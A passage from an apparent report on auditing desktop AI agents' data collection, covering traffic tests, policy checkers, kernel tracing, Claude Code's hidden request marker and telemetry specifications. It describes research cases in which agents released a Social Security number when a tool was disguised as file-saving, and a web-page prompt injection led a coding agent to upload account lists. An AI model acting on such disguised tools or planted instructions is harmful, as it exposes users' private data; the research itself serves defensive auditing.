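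The researchers have no evidence that the recipients read any conversations. But they planted test links in Grok chats, and Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, reports that requests for those links came from 70 different internet addresses in 14 countries over the following hours and days. Some software had evidently found the links, but it isn't clear from the requests who was running it.

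The study also found that if a user accepted all cookies, Claude's website sent events to an Anthropic address, and Anthropic's servers forwarded them to eleven advertising platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok. Rejecting cookies prevented this. A proxy on the user's machine can capture the events sent to Anthropic but not the forwarding. The team learned about the forwarding from configuration data that the website downloads, so it would not have found the eleven recipients if Anthropic had kept that data on its own servers.

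### AudAgent: turning a policy into rules

In these studies, people compared the traffic with the vendor's statements. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a program that makes this comparison automatically while an agent runs.

AudAgent first turns the privacy policy into rules. Four language models read the policy separately and list, for each type of data, how the company collects and uses it, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent keeps only the data types that at least three of the models found. If each model is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, agreement by three of the four raises the probability of being right to 1/(1 + (0.2/0.8)²), or about 94 percent, where the exponent is the margin of the three-to-one vote. The true figure is probably lower, because models trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes, and Zheng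 and colleagues concede that independence is an idealisation.

The second stage labels the agent's traffic. Microsoft's Presidio detector runs on the user's machine and looks for names, email addresses and other personal data passing between the user, the model and outside tools. AudAgent then adds the details the rules refer to. In the paper's example, a user gives an agent an email address and asks it to send a welcome message through Gmail, which takes up to three seconds. AudAgent records that the user provided the address directly, that it was relevant to the task, that Gmail received it, and that the agent held it for three seconds.

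Next, AudAgent compares the labels with the rules. A policy may use the term "contact information" where the detector reports an email address, so the program uses a hierarchy of terms to match them. For each data type, it builds a small state machine that advances when a condition in the policy holds and gets stuck when one fails. AudAgent reports a violation when the machine gets stuck or when the policy doesn't mention that type of data. A web page shows each transfer as it happens, with violations in red. AudAgent can also block violations. It added between 0.12 and 0.51 seconds to a task, after a start-up delay of about four seconds.

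The detector makes a lot of errors. In 100 test prompts, it found 75 percent of the personal data, and 86 percent of its detections were correct. In 100 samples from a harder collection, the figures fell to 52 and 64 percent. Data that the detector misses never reaches the rules, so a session with no red marks can still contain violations.

A worse problem is that the retention check measures only how long data stays in use within the agent's session, which was three seconds in the Gmail example. A product whose policy allows 30 days of retention will almost always pass, even if the vendor's servers keep the address for longer.

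### When the policy permits almost anything

Even a perfect detector can only catch violations of the text it checks against. In the paper's main demonstration, a user asks an agent running on Claude to look up a friend called Bob and complete his contact details. The agent puts Bob's personal email address into a web search, and AudAgent flags a violation of a rule that the researchers had written themselves, which forbids disclosing certain addresses. With Anthropic's policy alone, the run would apparently have passed, because that policy allowed the agent to collect and process Bob's data even though Bob, like the colleague in the MacStories diary, had not agreed to anything.

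The researchers found the same gap with Social Security numbers. They asked four agents, each built on a different vendor's model, to search the web for the user's number, and all four refused. When they disguised the search tool as one for saving files, the Claude and Gemini agents handed over the number. The DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation first, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. None of the four vendors' policies explicitly protected these numbers, so Zheng and colleagues added their own rule to block them.

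Some passages can't become rules. Policies describe purposes with phrases like "to provide and improve our services", and AudAgent reduces these to whether the data was relevant to the task. OpenAI's policy explains its retention periods partly by listing factors the company considers, which give a tester no number to check. If a product that takes only what it needs and one that takes everything would both match the policy, a match doesn't distinguish them.

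A vendor can also remove a mismatch by editing the policy. On 15 August 2026, OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers to its policy, three months after the IMDEA team published its first findings. The researchers leave open whether the two are connected. A tester who compared the same traffic with the old and new policies could reach opposite conclusions, so a test report also needs to include the policy's text and date.

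Specific privacy claims are easier to test. Harpa's claim not to collect user data, for example, was specific enough to be false. The IMDEA team also tested whether services respected a user's choice to reject cookies, which doesn't require interpreting a privacy policy. According to Rijo, 80.8 percent of the third-party services stayed active after the user rejected cookies. That figure alone could overstate the problem because some of those services may be necessary to run the site, but Cornelißen reports that trackers at four of the nine services kept collecting data. EU law requires consent before a website uses tracking pixels or persistent identifiers, although the team did not declare any vendor in breach.

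### What encrypted traffic gives away

All these tests rely on decryption, which requires control of the machine and permission to read what is on it. An employer may control the machine but lack that permission, and a network operator usually has neither. Both can still see the destination, size, direction and timing of each packet.

Network traffic patterns reveal something about what an agent is doing. For example, when Claude Code searches the web, most of the traffic goes to the model's server, which runs the search, but when it opens a page, the user's machine looks up the site's name and downloads the page directly.

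Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, measured how much such patterns reveal. They ran agents 3,114 times on 20 kinds of task and recorded every packet along with the agent's own log. Each run has labels for whether it was malicious and for its scenario, such as answering general questions or operating an application. A language model used the logs to divide the runs into 40,049 segments and label the action in each, and the researchers sorted these labels into 47 groups. They then trained and tested 13 existing methods for classifying encrypted traffic, hiding the network addresses so that the methods had to work mainly from packet sizes, directions and timing.

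| What the methods had to identify | Possible answers | Accuracy of the methods | Accuracy of always giving the same common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a run was malicious | 2 | 0.904 to 0.981 | 0.904 |
| The scenario | 5 | 0.431 to 0.727 | about 0.33 |
| The action in one segment (eight methods) | 47 | 0.355 to 0.462 | 0.25 |

The first row is less impressive when read alongside the last column. Only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious, so a program that called everything harmless would score 0.904. Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Several were good at detecting attacks on websites, which involve a lot of distinctive network activity, but four of these missed every case in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape its sandbox. Writing malware produces much the same traffic as writing ordinary software, because the difference is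 in the encrypted text.

Scenarios with similar steps were also hard to tell apart. The methods misclassified 35 percent of the runs that assessed scientific evidence as general question answering, because both tasks consist mostly of searching and summarising. For single actions, more than 90 percent of the correct answers came from the ten most common groups, and the methods often failed on rare groups.

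An employer who used such a method to look for misuse would get mostly false alarms. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, caught 85 percent of the malicious runs and wrongly flagged 1.1 percent of the harmless ones. Suppose one in a thousand runs at a company is malicious. Among 100,000 runs, the method would catch 85 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 1,100 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 14 would be right. These rates are rough because the test included just 20 malicious runs.

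Simpler measurements are more useful to an employer. From traffic destinations, the employer can see which vendors' servers staff computers contact, including those of unapproved agents. From traffic volumes, it can detect an upload as large as Grok Build's. But without reading the content, it can't check a vendor's claims about the types of data it collects.

A regulator is in a better position because it can install the product on its own computer, sign in as an invented person and decrypt all the traffic without reading anyone's private data. An employer can do the same on a spare machine. Encrypted traffic from real users is then mainly useful for checking this test. If their computers send far more data than the test machine does, the test has probably missed something.

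Monitoring can harm the people monitored even when it leaves the encryption in place. Li and colleagues point out that attackers could use the same techniques to infer what users are doing. They cite earlier work in which researchers recovered the topics and some of the wording of chatbots' encrypted replies from the lengths of the pieces in which the replies arrived. An employer could keep a promise not to read staff's conversations with an agent and still learn what some of those conversations were about.

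## Inspecting the software on the user's machine

A client has to read data on the user's machine before sending it, so an auditor can look for evidence there as well as in the traffic. The operating system limits what the client can read, and the client usually leaves files behind. An auditor can also find behaviour in the client's code that a traffic test never triggered.

### What permissions allow

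macOS asks the user before it lets a program read most kinds of personal data. Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac* lists the permissions, four of which matter most for a desktop agent. Screen & System Audio Recording lets a program capture the screen. Input Monitoring lets it follow the keyboard and mouse while the user works in other programs. Full Disk Access opens every file, including Mail and Messages data and old backups. Accessibility, in Apple's description, lets a program run scripts and commands that control the Mac. That description doesn't mention reading, although this is the permission that exposes window text and typing. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* comes closer, with a warning that the user also gives the program access to "contact, calendar, and other information".

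A withheld permission limits what a program can collect, but the auditor has to consider the permissions together. A program with Accessibility permission can read the text of an open email even if it lacks the Screen Recording permission needed to take a screenshot of it.

A granted permission is much weaker evidence, because the settings page shows only that a program is allowed to record the screen, not when it did so or what it captured. According to Apple's *Control access to screen and system audio recording on Mac*, the program maker's own terms and privacy policy govern any data the program collects.

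Some vendors add their own, narrower permissions. Claude asks before it uses each application, and users can block particular ones, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. Anthropic's software enforces these limits, not macOS, and the company acknowledges that there is no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. For example, if Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic says it can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but an auditor would need to test this claim.

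Traditional Windows desktop programs don't use the system's permission prompts, and Windows privacy settings don't control their access to personal data, according to Microsoft's *Windows desktop apps and privacy*. A missing permission on Windows therefore doesn't show that a program lacks access, as a missing Screen Recording permission does on a Mac. In *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (February 2026), Microsoft promised phone-style prompts for files, cameras and microphones, and said AI agents would have to meet higher transparency standards. By August, a preview version of Windows had separate camera, microphone and location switches for each desktop program, as Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is getting a major privacy upgrade* (2026) confirmed by testing it. The switches don't cover the screen or the text in other windows, which are what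 a desktop agent mostly reads.

### What the indicators show

Both systems also display signs that a program is recording. On a Mac, the sign is a coloured dot in the menu bar. Apple's *Use Control Center on Mac* lists green for the camera, orange for the microphone and purple for system audio. Only one dot appears at a time, so the green dot from a video call can hide the others. According to Proofpoint's *Screen Recording Policy*, a manual for employee-monitoring software, the purple dot also appears when a program takes screenshots, and Proofpoint's own product can't hide it. Apple lists no indicator for the accessibility interface, so Computer History, which takes no screenshots, may give no sign in the menu bar.

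Since macOS 15, Apple has also periodically reminded users which programs can record the screen. The reminders were monthly at first (MacRumors, *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly*, 2024). After complaints, Apple made them less frequent for programs that people use regularly (MacRumors, *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency*, 2024), which include a desktop agent in daily use.

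Windows draws a yellow border around a window while a program captures it through the interface described in Microsoft's *Screen capture*. A program can ask the user for consent to remove the border, according to Microsoft's *GraphicsCaptureSession.IsBorderRequired Property*. Windows also keeps a seven-day history of which apps used the camera, contacts, screenshots and other resources, which Microsoft's *Privacy controls* presents as a way to check that an app behaves as expected. This history is closer to a record of collection than anything in the Mac's settings, but it shows only which resources an app accessed, not what data it took. Many desktop programs have bypassed the Windows privacy system, so an empty history is weak evidence that a desktop agent did not access these resources.

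### Files the agent leaves behind

The agent's own files can supply the missing content. In March 2026, the company Pluto Security examined Cowork, the feature of Anthropic's Mac app that carries out long tasks. Cowork runs commands inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, but it controls the user's screen and browser directly.

Cowork kept a transcript of each session that recorded every tool the agent used, the tool's inputs and outputs, the model's reasoning and the time. It saved screenshots as ordinary image files. An auditor could learn from these files which documents the agent had opened and what was on the screen when each screenshot was taken. They may have been the only detailed record available to a business customer, because Anthropic's cloud audit logs and data exports left out Cowork activity, according to its documentation at the time.

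The researchers then deleted a session in the app and looked at the disk again. The screenshots were gone. But Cowork often hands parts of a task to secondary agents, and their transcripts remained, with the contents of files they had read and possibly copies of screenshots. The main log still held the user's messages as plain text. Any program on the Mac could read these files. A user who deleted a session in order to remove a confidential document could reasonably have believed it was gone. (Anthropic may have changed this since, as it updates the app often.)

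Cowork also stored 174 of the settings that Anthropic's server had sent it in a file. During the research, the setting for computer use changed from off to on without an update to the app. A tester can save this file with the traffic capture to record which settings were in effect.

However, the vendor decides what its client writes to these logs. An entry recording that the agent opened a tax return is good evidence that it did, since a vendor has no reason to invent such an entry. If there is no entry, that is weaker evidence that the agent didn't open the file, because the client may have read it through a component that writes no log.

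### Tracing the agent from outside

If the agent's logs are incomplete, its actions can be recorded from outside it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a free program that does this on Linux. The program uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection.

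AgentSight intercepts the agent's encryption functions to copy each message to the model before encryption and each reply after decryption. It also records in the kernel which programs the agent starts, which files they open and which addresses they contact. It links the two streams in three ways. It tracks which process started which, so it can attribute the actions of a program the agent launched to the agent. It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply. And it matches file names, web addresses and commands in the reply against those in the actions that follow. A second language model reads the combined record and reports anything suspicious.

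In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a list of the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and showed the sequence from the web page to the upload. The second model classified the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task.

AgentSight has two advantages over a proxy for checking a vendor's promises. It reads messages before the client encrypts them for the network, so certificate pinning doesn't block it. It also follows every process the agent starts. cereblab's first analysis of Grok Build went wrong because a separate process handled the uploads, and AgentSight would probably have traced that process. If a client encrypts its archives before sending them, as ZCode does, the trace would miss the contents of the upload but could show which files the client had opened beforehand.

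AgentSight slowed Claude Code only slightly in tests. It added 0.4 percent to the time for compiling a project, 3.4 percent for reading one and 4.9 percent for writing code, an average of 2.9 percent. The exact figures are unreliable because the researchers ran each task only three times with and without the tool, and a remote model's response time varies.

The blind spots matter more because they include most desktop agents. According to the current documentation for eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, live tracing works only on Linux and needs administrator rights. On a Mac or Windows computer, the tool falls back on session files that the agent itself wrote, so the auditor is again relying on the vendor's logs. Cursor and Claude's desktop app both use Electron, a framework for building desktop apps. AgentSight can't trace Cursor because Electron keeps its encryption functions where the tool can't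 easily find them.

Even on Linux, the kernel events in the paper are mostly file accesses, network connections and program starts. A screenshot or a read through the accessibility interface is none of these, so it would show up only if its content later went out in a message. Matching by time would also fail for a recorder like Computer History, which collects first and uploads minutes later. If the second model runs on a vendor's server, the auditor is sending that vendor a full record of the session.

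### The hidden marker in Claude Code

Recording methods capture only what happens during the test, whereas reading the program can reveal what it would do on someone else's computer. A Reddit user, LegitMichel777, first exposed such a case in Claude Code in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. Thereallo, who had inspected the installed program out of concern for privacy, then published the relevant code on 30 June in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026).

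Claude Code's instructions to the model include a sentence giving today's date, and one function could change that sentence's punctuation. It replaced the apostrophe in "Today's" with one of three lookalike characters, depending on whether the address the user connected through was on a list of domains, contained the name of a Chinese AI lab, or both. It changed the hyphens in the date to slashes if the computer's clock was set to Shanghai or Urumqi time. The four possible apostrophes and two date formats give eight combinations, or three bits of information. Agentpedia's *Claude Code hidden signal explained* counts about 147 domains, belonging to Chinese companies and to resellers of access to Claude, and 11 lab keywords. Anthropic had disguised both lists in the program so that a simple text search wouldn't find them.

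The function did nothing for people who connected straight to Anthropic. It ran only when the user had pointed Claude Code at another address, such as a reseller or an employer's gateway. "Flagged Chinese users" is therefore a little too broad. The code marked a time zone and an address, so someone in Berlin who used a listed reseller got a mark, and someone in Shanghai who connected directly did not. (Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, so many developers there do go through intermediaries.)

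Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team called the code an experiment, launched in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's answers. Shihipar said the team had since built stronger protections and would remove the code in the next day's release. The explanation is plausible, since the lists fit that purpose. But it doesn't cover what Anthropic did with the accounts it marked, or why the release notes for version 2.1.91, where LegitMichel777 found the code first appeared, didn't mention it. Secrecy has some use, because resellers can avoid a check they know about. Thereallo argues that anyone determined could easily avoid this one anyway, so it mostly caught ordinary developers with unusual set-ups. Thereallo adds that Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field.

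Three bits about an address and a time zone reveal little compared with the source code that Claude Code sends anyway. The case matters because the marker was hard to find by other means. A canary search would have missed it, since the client copied no text from the user. A tester in Europe with a direct connection would have captured a normal sentence every time. Thereallo's copy had a valid signature from Anthropic, but that showed only who had released it.

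### Grok Build's published source

Thereallo had to work from a compressed version of the code with meaningless function names. Published source code is far easier to read. xAI released 844,530 lines of source code in July 2026 after the outcry over Grok Build's uploads.

Willison inspected the release with Claude Code's help and found remnants of the old upload code. One file could still send data to Google's cloud storage, but the function for uploading a session's state now only returned a fixed error. Open Source For You, a technology magazine, reported that a server-side flag had disabled the uploads. The difference matters because xAI could reverse a flag without updating the client, but would need to release a new version to restore the function. Willison's account is more reliable on session-state uploads because it includes the function's name. Both accounts could be right about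 different parts of the code.

Neither reading establishes what the installed program does. Git gives each saved version of a project, called a commit, its own identifier. *Grok Build Is Now Open Source* (2026) reports that the official Mac program, version 0.2.102, included the identifier of a commit that wasn't in the public repository. The program and the public copy may simply come from different days, because SpaceXAI periodically copies the code from a larger private repository, according to *Grok Build*, the public repository's introductory page. But an outsider can't confirm that, or tell how the two differ.

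The release also didn't let anyone outside xAI compare the code before and after the incident, because it was a single commit with no history and didn't include the version that cereblab had caught uploading repositories. xAI has since published newer snapshots, which readers can at least compare with each other. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5163763e703c* (2026) recorded one from 15 August.

A released program can also lack features that are in its source code. Claude Code's leaked source included an always-on background agent called Kairos, but *Inside Claude Code* explains that Anthropic's build settings had switched it off in the public version. Someone who read only the source could have wrongly concluded that the released program ran this agent.

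### Matching the source to the program

Reproducible builds let outsiders check whether the vendor's download matches its published source. For each release, the vendor publishes the source and complete build instructions, which specify the exact version of the compiler and every outside component and remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time of day. Anyone who follows the instructions should get the same program, byte for byte. If its hash matches that of the vendor's download (excluding the vendor's signature, which nobody else can produce), findings about the source also apply to the installed program.

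Signing updates stops an outsider from sending the user a fake one, but the vendor could still sign a special version for one person. To prevent that, the vendor can enter every release in a transparency log, a public list that nobody can alter unnoticed, and have the client refuse any update that isn't on it.

Projects that take reproducibility seriously tend to promise it only within narrow limits. One example is Apache OpenDAL, a data-access library unrelated to desktop agents. Its *Reproducible source archives* guarantees identical archives of source code but expressly excludes the compiled programs, which are what most users install.

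Grok Build seems to be the only agent whose build process an outsider has publicly examined. *Grok Build Is Now Open Source* found a signed Mac program but no complete build instructions, no label tying a release to a public commit, and no signed statement linking the program to its source. A cautious developer can instead compile Grok Build from the public code and use that copy. OpenAI also publishes the source code of its command-line agent, Codex, which Willison puts at 950,933 lines. Reproducible builds would do little to help outsiders check Claude's desktop app or the ChatGPT app, because their full source isn't public.

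Even with a perfect match, a server-side flag could still change the program's behaviour. Anthropic added a setting called `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS` to Claude Code on 6 November (Anthropic, 2026). If it does what its name suggests, a tester could use it to prevent such changes.

### Windows Recall, tested twice

Microsoft's Recall has had more outside scrutiny than any other screen recorder, all of it concerning data on the user's disk. Before the planned 2024 launch, the security researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that Recall stored screenshots and their text in an unencrypted database, from which malware could have copied them. Microsoft put the feature on hold that June.

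Microsoft released the redesigned version of Recall in April 2025. It is off unless the user turns it on, as SecurityWeek reported, and users can remove it altogether. Recall encrypts its database and processes the contents in an enclave, a protected area of memory that other programs can't read. The user has to confirm their identity with Windows Hello, usually by face or fingerprint, before the enclave decrypts anything.

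Hagenah tested Recall again and reported a new weakness to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that Hagenah found the encryption sound and called the enclave "rock solid". But to show users their history, the enclave has to pass decrypted screenshots to an ordinary program with little protection. Once the user has signed in to Recall, malware running under the same account can collect what the enclave passes to that program. Windows Central's *Why this Windows Recall feature raises real security questions* reports that even without a sign-in, the malware can get the most recent snapshots and some details of the database, or delete the entire history.

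Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying that this behaviour fits Recall's documented design. That is right in a narrow sense, since nobody broke the enclave or the encryption. However, according to the same documentation, the design "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to ride along with a user authentication", and Hagenah's demonstration did ride along with one. "Restricts" is weaker than "prevents", but few users would have expected the design to allow this.

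Hagenah's finding concerns what other programs can take from Recall and has no bearing on Microsoft's separate claim that Recall sends nothing to the company. According to daily.dev's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction*, Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, confirmed the finding and also noticed that Recall's database records kinds of user activity that Microsoft hadn't disclosed. The daily.dev article is a short summary and doesn't list them.

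## Published telemetry specifications and privacy labels

Most privacy policies are too vague for a tester to compare with an agent's captured traffic. Some software makers also publish a telemetry specification, which lists the events their program reports about its own use. A full entry gives the event's name, what triggers it, the fields it contains, their purpose, who receives them and how long the recipient keeps them.

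The example entry below is for an imaginary desktop agent. The last column gives the evidence that would disprove each line.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative text | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Event name | `screen_capture.sent`, recorded for every screenshot that leaves the machine | A screenshot in the traffic with no matching event |
| Trigger | Once per step of a task the user has started, never between tasks | An upload while the agent is idle |
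| Fields | Image of the one window the user approved, time, task number, app version, and nothing else | A fifth field, or an image that shows another window |
| Purpose | Choosing the agent's next action | Records inside the vendor |
| Recipient | `model.vendor.example` only | The same image going to a second address |
| Retention | 24 hours | The vendor's storage and backups |

A user with an intercepting proxy could refute four of the six lines with a single example. The user can't check purpose or retention, but a specific number gives an auditor or regulator something definite to check. Without the words "and nothing else", an extra field would not contradict any of the lines.

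### OpenTelemetry's common vocabulary

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines shared formats for the data that programs report about their own operation. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to an agent's operations. A program records each operation as a span, a timed record with named fields called attributes. A `chat` span covers one model call and can include the model's name and the amount of text it processed. An `execute_tool` span covers one tool use, such as running a command.

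OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns each attribute a requirement level. The operation name is required and the amount of text is recommended. All attributes that contain the user's material are opt-in, including the chat history, the model's replies, and tool arguments and results. Under the conventions, developers should not record instructions, inputs or outputs by default. Developers who want this content can record it on the span, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span.

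For the second option, a program may offer a hook, which lets developers attach their own code to handle the content. Under the conventions, the hook should work independently of the opt-in switches, so an auditor who finds the switches off can't conclude that the program saves no prompts.

The conventions also don't cover who receives the data or how long recipients keep it, both of which a privacy specification needs to include. They have no separate attribute for screenshots, so a screenshot would appear inside a model's input or a tool's result, with nothing to indicate which windows it showed.

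The standard is also unfinished. In May 2026 the database company Greptime (2026) found that the AI conventions were still in "Development" status, with no public timeline for a stable version. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June, and that repository had no official release as of 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Attribute names still change. For example, the name of the attribute for text written to a model's cache used to contain `cache_creation` and now contains `cache_write`, so a script written for one version can miss data from another.

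### Telemetry for the customer and telemetry for the vendor

Many agents produce two streams of telemetry. One goes to a server the customer runs, called a collector, usually so that an employer can track costs and audit what agents did. The other goes to the vendor. Both may use the same format, and readers can easily mistake documentation of the first for documentation of the second.

Anthropic documents each event that Claude Code can send to a customer's telemetry collector. Claude Code sends none of these events until someone configures it to. When the user submits a prompt, it reports the prompt's length but redacts the text. When a tool finishes, it reports the tool's name, how long it ran, whether it succeeded, and the size of its input and result. Separate settings add prompt text, tool arguments, tool output, and complete model requests.

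Turning on `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` also logs Claude's responses, unless the administrator has set the separate variable for responses. Anthropic also offers a version of Claude's desktop app for companies that run the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress*, recent releases of that version can't record prompts without also recording responses. An employer that missed these details could wrongly tell its staff that it logs only their questions.

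For signed-in users, each event also includes an email address and account number. Anthropic says that the email address goes only to the customer's collector, which can be checked with a proxy. But users whose questions are logged may care more about their employer reading them than about Anthropic receiving an error report.

Anthropic describes its own telemetry much more briefly. Its *Data usage* page says that Claude Code sends the company "latency, reliability, and usage patterns", without code or file paths, and sends errors to Sentry, an error-tracking service. Users can turn off either kind of reporting. A file path captured in the usage data would disprove the claim that it contains none, but the page doesn't list the fields that Claude Code sends.

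The same page has more useful detail about an exception. Before Claude Code opens a web page, it sends the site's name to `api.anthropic.com` to check it against a blocklist, even if the customer uses another company's servers for the model, and even if they have disabled "nonessential traffic". Without this documentation, a tester who had disabled that traffic and then saw the connection might accuse Anthropic of ignoring the setting. Users can also learn from the page that Anthropic receives the names of sites their agent opens, which they might not have guessed.

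*Telemetry and egress* lists the server names for each kind of traffic and says that, with four settings switched on, the app makes "no outbound connections to Anthropic-operated hosts at runtime". The one exception is `downloads.claude.ai`, which supplies software at the start of a session unless the customer used the offline installer. A company can test this from its firewall log without decrypting anything, because server names are usually visible even in encrypted traffic. An obvious first test is to have the agent open a web page, since *Telemetry and egress* doesn't mention the blocklist check.

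If only some of the settings are on, the log is less informative. `api.anthropic.com` handles update checks, usage telemetry and a directory of add-ons, so the tester has to decrypt the traffic to tell which of these a connection is for.

OpenAI's Codex also separates the two streams. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, the export to a customer's collector is off by default and redacts prompts unless the user chooses otherwise. However, the event recorded when a tool finishes includes a snippet of the tool's output. If the tool printed a confidential file, part of that file could reach the collector even with the prompt redacted.

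Codex also sends OpenAI usage and health metrics by default. OpenAI has published a catalogue of these metrics and their fields, and Anthropic has published no equivalent. A metric about a tool, for instance, includes the tool's name but not the command it ran. The catalogue also lists the source file that defines most of the metrics. Codex's code is public, so a reader can check the catalogue against the code as well as the traffic.

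BrowserOS publishes a short telemetry specification for BrowserOS neo, its browser for AI agents, and says it lists "every field that goes out". According to the specification, the browser reports when it starts and stops, the names of AI tools as they connect or disconnect, its version number and the user's operating system. It sends these reports to PostHog, an analytics company, with no user identifier. However, PostHog's event format requires some kind of identifier, so a tester should check whether it changes between launches. If it stayed the same, PostHog could link one person's sessions.

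The coding agent AtomCode comes closest to publishing the full set of details. Its specification lists seven event types, the fields they share, the address that receives the data, and a retention period of 90 days for raw data, with aggregates kept indefinitely. The specification describes the telemetry as anonymous, but the shared fields include a device number that persists until the user deletes the program's folder, and the user's account ID whenever they are logged in. The specification alone is enough to show that the account ID isn't anonymous, without capturing network traffic.

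### Reviewing new collection in public

In all these cases the vendor decides privately what to collect and documents it afterwards. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviews most new measurements in public before collecting them. An engineer fills in a form explaining what question the data would answer, why Mozilla needs the answer, whether it could get the answer without collecting data, and how long collection would last. A reviewer called a data steward then checks the request. Mozilla sorts data by sensitivity into four categories. Technical data and records of how people use Firefox's features can be collected by default, while the content of communications, browsing activity and highly sensitive data need a further review and normally the user's consent.

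The engineer also has to define the measurement in a file in Firefox's source code, with a description, a link to the review, a contact and an expiry date. Mozilla generates its public data dictionary, the Glean Dictionary, from these files. Because Firefox uses the same definitions to record the data, the dictionary is less likely to go out of date than a page maintained by hand. Users can open `about:telemetry` in Firefox to see what their own copy has recorded. Outsiders can follow the review, but it isn't independent because the stewards work on Mozilla's behalf.

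The developers of Go, Google's programming language, restrict collection further. Go's tools only count events, according to the Go team's *Go Telemetry*. For example, starting the Go language server from the editor VS Code adds one to a counter named `gopls/client:vscode`. Crash counters also record which functions in Go's own tools were running, but nothing from the user's code. By default, the counts never leave the computer.

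If the user opts in, the tools compile a report about once a week and may upload it. The report contains only counters on a public upload list. To add one, somebody has to file a public proposal with a definition of the chart they want to draw from it, and a member of the Go team approves or declines it. A program then generates the new upload list from the approved charts. Go's website publishes the uploaded data, and a copy of each report stays on the user's disk. An outsider can therefore compare the list of permitted counters, a report that a computer sent, and the published results. (Two of the team's own pages disagree about which folder holds the copy. The Go team's *Privacy Policy* gives a different name from the main guide, which is a reminder that even careful documentation contains mistakes.)

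The upload list works somewhat like a server-side flag, since Google can change it without updating the tools. But Go distributes the list through a tamper-evident system, which makes it hard to give one user a different version unnoticed.

The Go team's first telemetry design, in early 2023, would have uploaded data unless users opted out. After a public argument, the team made it opt-in. The team estimates that about 16,000 participants are enough for useful statistics, which weakens the common claim that telemetry has to be on by default. Experienced programmers are more likely to opt in, which skews the sample, so the team added a prompt in editors to reach others. Go's design suits data about how often people use a feature, but it can't replace the screenshots that a desktop agent's model needs, because screenshots can't be reduced to counts.

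### Windows 10 and the Diagnostic Data Viewer

Microsoft began documenting Windows telemetry in detail only after regulators objected to it. In July 2016 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, gave the company three months to stop collecting what the agency considered excessive data through Windows 10. That data included which apps people installed and how long they spent in each one.

In April 2017 Microsoft published a list of the events it collected at the Basic setting and a summary of what it collected at the Full setting. The CNIL closed its case that June, noting that Microsoft had cut the volume of data it collected at the Basic setting by almost half. But in October the Dutch authority concluded that Microsoft was still breaking the law, because people using the default settings weren't told clearly what the company collected and so couldn't validly consent.

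In January 2018 Microsoft announced the Diagnostic Data Viewer, an app that shows users the diagnostic events from their own computers. It is more informative than a list of fields because it shows their values as well as their names. But Microsoft writes both the viewer and the telemetry, so a careful tester would check the viewer at least once against an independent capture.

Microsoft's documentation covered Windows but not the events sent by Office, and its viewer did not show those events either. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security hired a consultancy, Privacy Company, to test the version of Office used across the Dutch government. In November 2018, Privacy Company reported that Office could send between 23,000 and 25,000 types of event, compared with about 1,000 to 1,200 for Windows. Some Office events contained content, such as the subject lines of emails.

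Microsoft then documented the Office events and added them to the viewer. Privacy Company tested again in 2019 and found that Microsoft had dealt with the high risks in the desktop programs, but that at least three Office apps for iPhones were sending usage data to an American marketing company.

The same consultancy later assessed an AI product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. In December 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and colleges, advised its members against using Copilot, partly because Microsoft had not made clear what personal data it stored about people's use of the product. SURF softened this advice in September 2025 after Microsoft made changes.

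### What a specification can leave out

The main objection to telemetry specifications is that they contain only what the vendor chose to declare. xAI could have published a complete and accurate list of Grok Build's usage events without mentioning that the product uploaded whole repositories. Worse, a detailed list might have reassured people who would otherwise have tested the product.

The usual argument for publishing a telemetry list is that it lets anyone identify undeclared traffic as a breach. A tester who finds an unexpected upload only has to show that it isn't on the list, rather than argue about whether a phrase like "improve our services" covers it. A list also makes automated policy checking easier, because the program doesn't have to interpret vague clauses.

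This reply is sound only if the vendor presents its list of events as complete, as BrowserOS does, and keeps dated versions of it. OpenAI introduces Codex's log events as "representative event types", so an unlisted event would not contradict the list. Without dated versions, a vendor could add a missing event to the list after someone finds it.

Free-text fields are harder to check. Claude Code's hidden marker changed the punctuation in a sentence the client was already going to send, so a check of field names would have found nothing wrong. A specification can prevent this in fields limited to numbers or a fixed set of options, but an agent's prompts and screenshots are free-form.

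Being able to detect a breach helps only if somebody looks for one. App-store privacy labels are the largest test of whether declarations stay accurate when few people check them.

### Privacy labels in the app stores

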